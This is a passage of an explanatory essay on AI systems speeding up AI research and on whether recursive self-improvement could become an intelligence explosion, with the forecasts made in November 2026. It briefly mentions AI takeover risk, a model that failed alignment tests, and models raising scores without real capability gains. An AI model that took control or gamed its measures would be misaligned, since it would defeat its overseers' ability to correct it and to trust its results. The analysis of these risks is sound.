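The factor of two and the employees' factor of 12 are compatible because they measure different things. Models improve partly through more computing and partly through better software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that get more out of each chip. AI mainly speeds up the software part, and even there researchers have to wait for experiments to run.

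Cotra estimates how much faster the researchers must have become. Suppose that computing and software each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing still contributes one, software has to contribute three. Cotra then assumes that software progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on the computing available for experiments:

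software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computing).

If the computing available for experiments stays the same, tripling software progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI. The estimate rises to about ten after adjusting for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. That is worth much more than hiring ten times as many people, since a large team spends much of its time coordinating.

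The answer is very sensitive to the starting figure. The same steps, without the final adjustment and with AI responsible for the whole increase, give these results across METR's range:

| Pace of overall progress | Pace of software progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× |

The estimate ranges from 2.6 to 25, so it is weak evidence about whether AI does 85 percent of the work. At the low end, AI might do as little as 62 percent of it, and at the high end it would have to do at least 96 percent. Cotra notes that the central figure of 10 is close to the 12 in the October poll. That is mildly reassuring, but the poll was an informal vote and Cotra's model is deliberately simple, so the match could easily be luck.

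### Choosing what to work on

The work left to people is mostly deciding which problems are worth pursuing, which results to believe and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic says large gaps in performance remain wherever Claude has to use judgment in choosing goals. METR's November update, in which models failed to design useful new tests of AI, also supports this.

Anthropic has tried to measure one part of this judgment. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the human or the AI had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time a few months later. The result shows that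 the models are improving, but not that Claude has better judgment than researchers overall, because every moment in the sample is a human mistake.

Linch draws a stronger conclusion from METR's assessment. The models of 2026 could solve famous mathematical problems but could not run a medium-sized internet business on their own. Linch argues that AI research must be more like mathematics than like business, since these models sped it up a great deal. This may be true of the parts that Claude already does, but it doesn't follow for the parts that people kept, which they may have kept because those parts are less like mathematics.

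Anthropic responds to such doubts by arguing that great ideas matter less than one might think. Inventions like the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. The company estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the total work. If that share is 5 percent and Claude does everything else, people would still decide what each new model should be, but Amdahl's formula would allow a speed-up of up to 20 times, three times the maximum at Ismail's 85 percent.

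## Whether self-improving AI would keep speeding up

A laboratory that automated its research and worked ten times as fast would make a decade of progress in a year. That might be fast enough for Ismail's "soon", but only if the gain lasted. The pace would fall again if each improvement were much harder to find than the last, but progress would keep accelerating if each one made the next arrive sooner. The statistician I. J. Good called this acceleration an intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual activities could design an even better machine.

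### A simple model of the loop

Forecasters often model this loop with equations adapted from economics. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces several recent versions to a 1995 theory by the economist Charles Jones about how research drives growth. What grows in these models is software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI gets out of a given chip. The simplest version has two assumptions:

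1. Whenever total research effort to date doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. In other words, efficiency is proportional to total effort raised to the power r. The number r is called the returns to research.
2. AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling efficiency also doubles the rate at which research gets done.

By the first assumption, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency once. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. By the second, AI is now doing research twice as fast, which halves the time. So each doubling takes

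2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and when r is below 1, they get longer. Suppose the first takes 10 weeks:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 13.5 weeks | 10 weeks | 8.9 weeks |
| Fifth doubling | 33 weeks | 10 weeks | 6.3 weeks |
| Tenth doubling | 145 weeks | 10 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| All ten together | 10 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |

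With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before, so the total time never exceeds about 92 weeks, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the model implies that efficiency would become infinite in less than two years. Hardly anyone expects that, and something missing from the model must take over first. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, so the loop slows down even though AI does all the work.

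If Ismail meant that capability will keep doubling every 10 weeks, his claim matches this model only when r is exactly 1. For any other value of r, the doubling time would change, so it would be 10 weeks only briefly.

### How uncertain r is

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimated that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If r is 0.4, the second doubling would take 28 weeks and the fifth about 12 years. If it is 3.6, the whole infinite series of doublings would take 26 weeks.

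A better estimate is hard to get because nobody has good records of how much effort went into past improvements, and estimates of software efficiency are rough. The value may also change as researchers use up the easier ideas. Ord adds that even an accurate measurement over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because that depends on how returns behave over the whole course of growth.

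A more recent analysis leans towards the low end. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that they concluded ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't by itself mean that r is below 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.8 times as much effort as the one before, but the loop still accelerates because the AI workforce doubles each time. The loop slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much effort as the one before.

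### The time around the loop

The equations above assume that every improvement starts helping with research the moment someone finds it. In practice, developers first have to build the improvement into a model, train the model and start using it. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. He calls the time each trip around the loop takes the "generation time".

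Growth can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many trips around the self-improvement loop fit in before then. This is possible if the trips get shorter fast enough. Trips of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one year. Trips of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total exceeds any limit, so growth never becomes infinite, no matter how much each trip contributes. If the trips shrink only slightly faster than that, a tiny gain on each one can be enough. The date when growth becomes infinite, if there is one, therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the trips get shorter.

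Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can shorten the loop towards zero. A new way of making chips can take decades, and a better method of pretraining (the first stage of training) takes months. An agent can rewrite the program that surrounds it in seconds, but that is a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements. He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have phases:

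1. Human researchers drive steady exponential growth.
2. AI takes over the work, the loop gets shorter and growth speeds up.
3. The loop reaches its shortest possible time, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Growth levels off as the system approaches some limit, such as the best that its type of software or hardware can do.

This is a convincing argument against the infinity, but Ismail's prediction doesn't require one. In the example with r = 1.2, efficiency grows about a millionfold in the first 83 weeks, before any doubling takes less than a week. If the shortest possible loop were a week, it would hardly affect growth until then. A minimum of several months would affect growth from the start, though one loop could still bring several doublings. Ord stresses that even without an explosion, AI research at ten times its old speed could be dangerously fast.

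The limits he describes apply more directly to the rest of Ismail's prediction. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Software efficiency is also narrower than intelligence. Doubling it lets a company run twice as many copies of a model, but the copies may all get stuck on the same problem.

### Chips and experiments

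AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which requires chips as well as labour. Ajeya Cotra's formula gives labour and experimental computing equal weight, so doubling AI labour alone makes research only 1.4 times as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2, that is 26 percent longer, whereas it would be 11 percent shorter if research depended on labour alone. The loop accelerates only if r is above 2.

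People who expect an explosion can answer that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If an experiment that needed 1,000 chips now needs 500, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold goes back to 1. This is probably true of small experiments. The largest training runs are different, because developers tend to use all the computing they have, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Anthropic's agents had this problem in April, when their result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. Adding researchers also can't make a training run finish sooner unless they find a way to shorten it.

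But the assumption of a fixed stock of chips is too pessimistic, because companies keep adding more. If the computing available for AI research doubled every nine months, as new capacity does in Epoch AI's figures, and r were 0.7, the time software efficiency takes to double would settle at about 17 weeks instead of continuing to lengthen. At r = 0.4, it would settle at a little over 13 months. Ismail's prediction could therefore still come true without an explosion, if investors kept paying for exponentially more chips.

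### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually an optimist, made the best-known case against an explosion that autumn in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that progress gets harder and takes exponentially more resources to keep up, so fully automated research would not be enough. He calls the estimate tentative and adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

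According to OpenAI figures summarised in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026), the company came to use 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If that relationship held throughout, each doubling of tokens per researcher brought roughly 7 percent more experiments per researcher.

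That is a poor return, but it depends on what each axis measures. Tokens measure how much the models wrote, and much of that may have been work that nobody would have paid a person to do. The number of experiments depends on how many chips OpenAI gives its researchers. If AI helped them choose better experiments, or get more from each one, neither number would reflect it. Evidence on the other side has the same problem. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites OpenAI's report that over one summer its heaviest users of AI increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. That shows how much they wanted the agents' help, but doesn't measure how much research they got for the money.

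The scale of a graph matters too, as it does for time horizons. In Ord's example, the ratings of chess programs have risen in roughly a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. So the same progress may show diminishing returns on one scale and increasing returns on another. Scores on a test that stops at 100 percent have to level off even if the systems taking it keep getting better.

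In his second article, Naam asks whether huge numbers of agents could make up for a weak loop. He finds that more agents solve many problems faster but do much less to raise the difficulty of the problems they can solve, and that the gains may stop altogether. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a similar point in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 post on Interconnects, where he expects more and more of the work to be repetition as companies add agents and computing power. A group of about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes prize problem in September, so large numbers can be useful on at least one very hard problem, though nobody has reported how far a hundred agents would have got.

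Naam also wrote in September that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. Six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. This is limited evidence against him, because the pace rises once when AI takes over work that people used to do, whatever the value of r. Only further rises, after AI is already doing nearly everything, would show that self-improvement keeps speeding itself up.

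The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that AI will do everything. In September Anthropic published a chart in which Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Narayanan notes that the chart's highest level of automation was still at zero. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, while people keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to describe but essential. He cites programming as a precedent, because many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship software only moderately faster. He also warns that researchers who all rely on similar models may end up with similar ideas.

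### The argument from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the other direction. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at almost everything, was probably most of a decade away. As of 13 November, he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible. His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later a group of AI agents solved a prize problem.

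Patel concedes that AI has done best on well-defined problems and has shown little ability to ask deep new questions. He thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, so settling many conjectures may be worth little to them, whereas a company training models wants whatever works, including many small improvements that nobody can explain. He also thinks that many discoveries in AI were possible before anyone made them. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told him that someone could have invented the transformer two years before its publication in 2017 by combining ideas that were already available. Models that can draw on the whole literature and work without tiring should be good at that kind of discovery.

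This works only if AI research is a verifiable domain, like mathematics. Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to measure, because a model can raise almost any score without becoming more capable in the way its developers wanted. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist. During pretraining, developers check how well a model predicts text it has never seen. They could also test how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. General improvements should show up on many such tests at once.

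His answer is good on reliability but weaker on speed and computing power. Lean can reject a bad proof of an ordinary theorem in minutes on one computer, while testing a new training method at full scale can take months and a large share of a company's chips. Smaller tests are quick, but someone has to judge which results will hold at full scale. In METR's November update, models were also poor at designing new tests of AI, which is the skill Wu's objection is about.

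Improving data might be easier to automate than improving measures. Patel reports a study that compared public collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that the data explained more of the progress in pretraining than the designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text better and generating useful artificial text. Machine-learning researchers did this without being experts in the text's subject matter, so an AI good at machine learning might do it too.

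### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's estimate, published on 5 November, prompted a round of new forecasts. Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, released one of the most dramatic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The report focuses on when a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50 percent.

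The forecasters' simpler methods, which extend recent trends, mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The latest date comes from employees' own estimates of their productivity. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to simulated futures that match METR's estimate. These methods rely heavily on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own figures, so several of them will be wrong together if Anthropic is unusual or METR's central estimate is too high. The forecasters take METR's report to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, but even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. This is a reason to doubt the model, and also some reason to doubt the measurement.

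The group has revised its forecasts in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised that figure to about 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. By November they judged that AI was speeding up research by as much as they had predicted in their scenario for five months later. They deserve credit for publishing these revisions, but a forecast that can move by years in one season will probably move again.

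Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, reached a similar view. He runs the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of AI taking over within the year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

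Others were less sure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if development continues at full speed. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, doesn't expect full automation until about 2040. The forecasts are for different events, so they need some care to compare:

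| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Above 50% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | End of 2027 | 35–65% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | November 2027 | About 33% |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | End of 2028 | Above 50% |
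| Erdil | The same | End of 2028 | About 20% |

Even Erdil, the most sceptical forecaster in the table, gives a one-in-five chance to something far more drastic than AI proving every famous conjecture. Ismail's optimism about speed was therefore well within the range of informed opinion by late November. But several of these forecasters wanted the companies to stop, while Ismail talked about cures.

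### Slowing down on purpose

Most of the highest probabilities assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but the people who gave them were trying to slow it. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said in a lecture, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He argues that China could otherwise steal the technology in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and that American companies would then feel unable to slow down even if their own models were going wrong.

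The companies had taken smaller steps. OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October because the model did badly in alignment tests. Postponing a release slows the self-improvement loop only if the company also stops using the model for its own research. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

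A more serious proposal from Amodei would directly lengthen Ord's generation time. He wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each generation takes 10 weeks of work and doubles software efficiency, the wait would lengthen each doubling to 19 to 23 weeks, and ten doublings would take about four years instead of two. Developers could recover some of the time by doing other research during the wait or by aiming for a bigger improvement in each generation.

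That plan needs legislation, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed it as "regulatory capture". On the day of Amodei's announcement, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, but he wanted international principles before a dedicated British law. In early December, no such agreement was close enough to change a forecast for 2027 by much.

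A pause would also weaken Ismail's claim about AI improving itself more than his other claims. Christiano's version would stop work on better algorithms but leave existing models in use. Mathematicians could still give them open problems, and with more computing power the models would probably solve many that they had failed to solve the first time. Drug companies could keep testing the drug candidates they already had.
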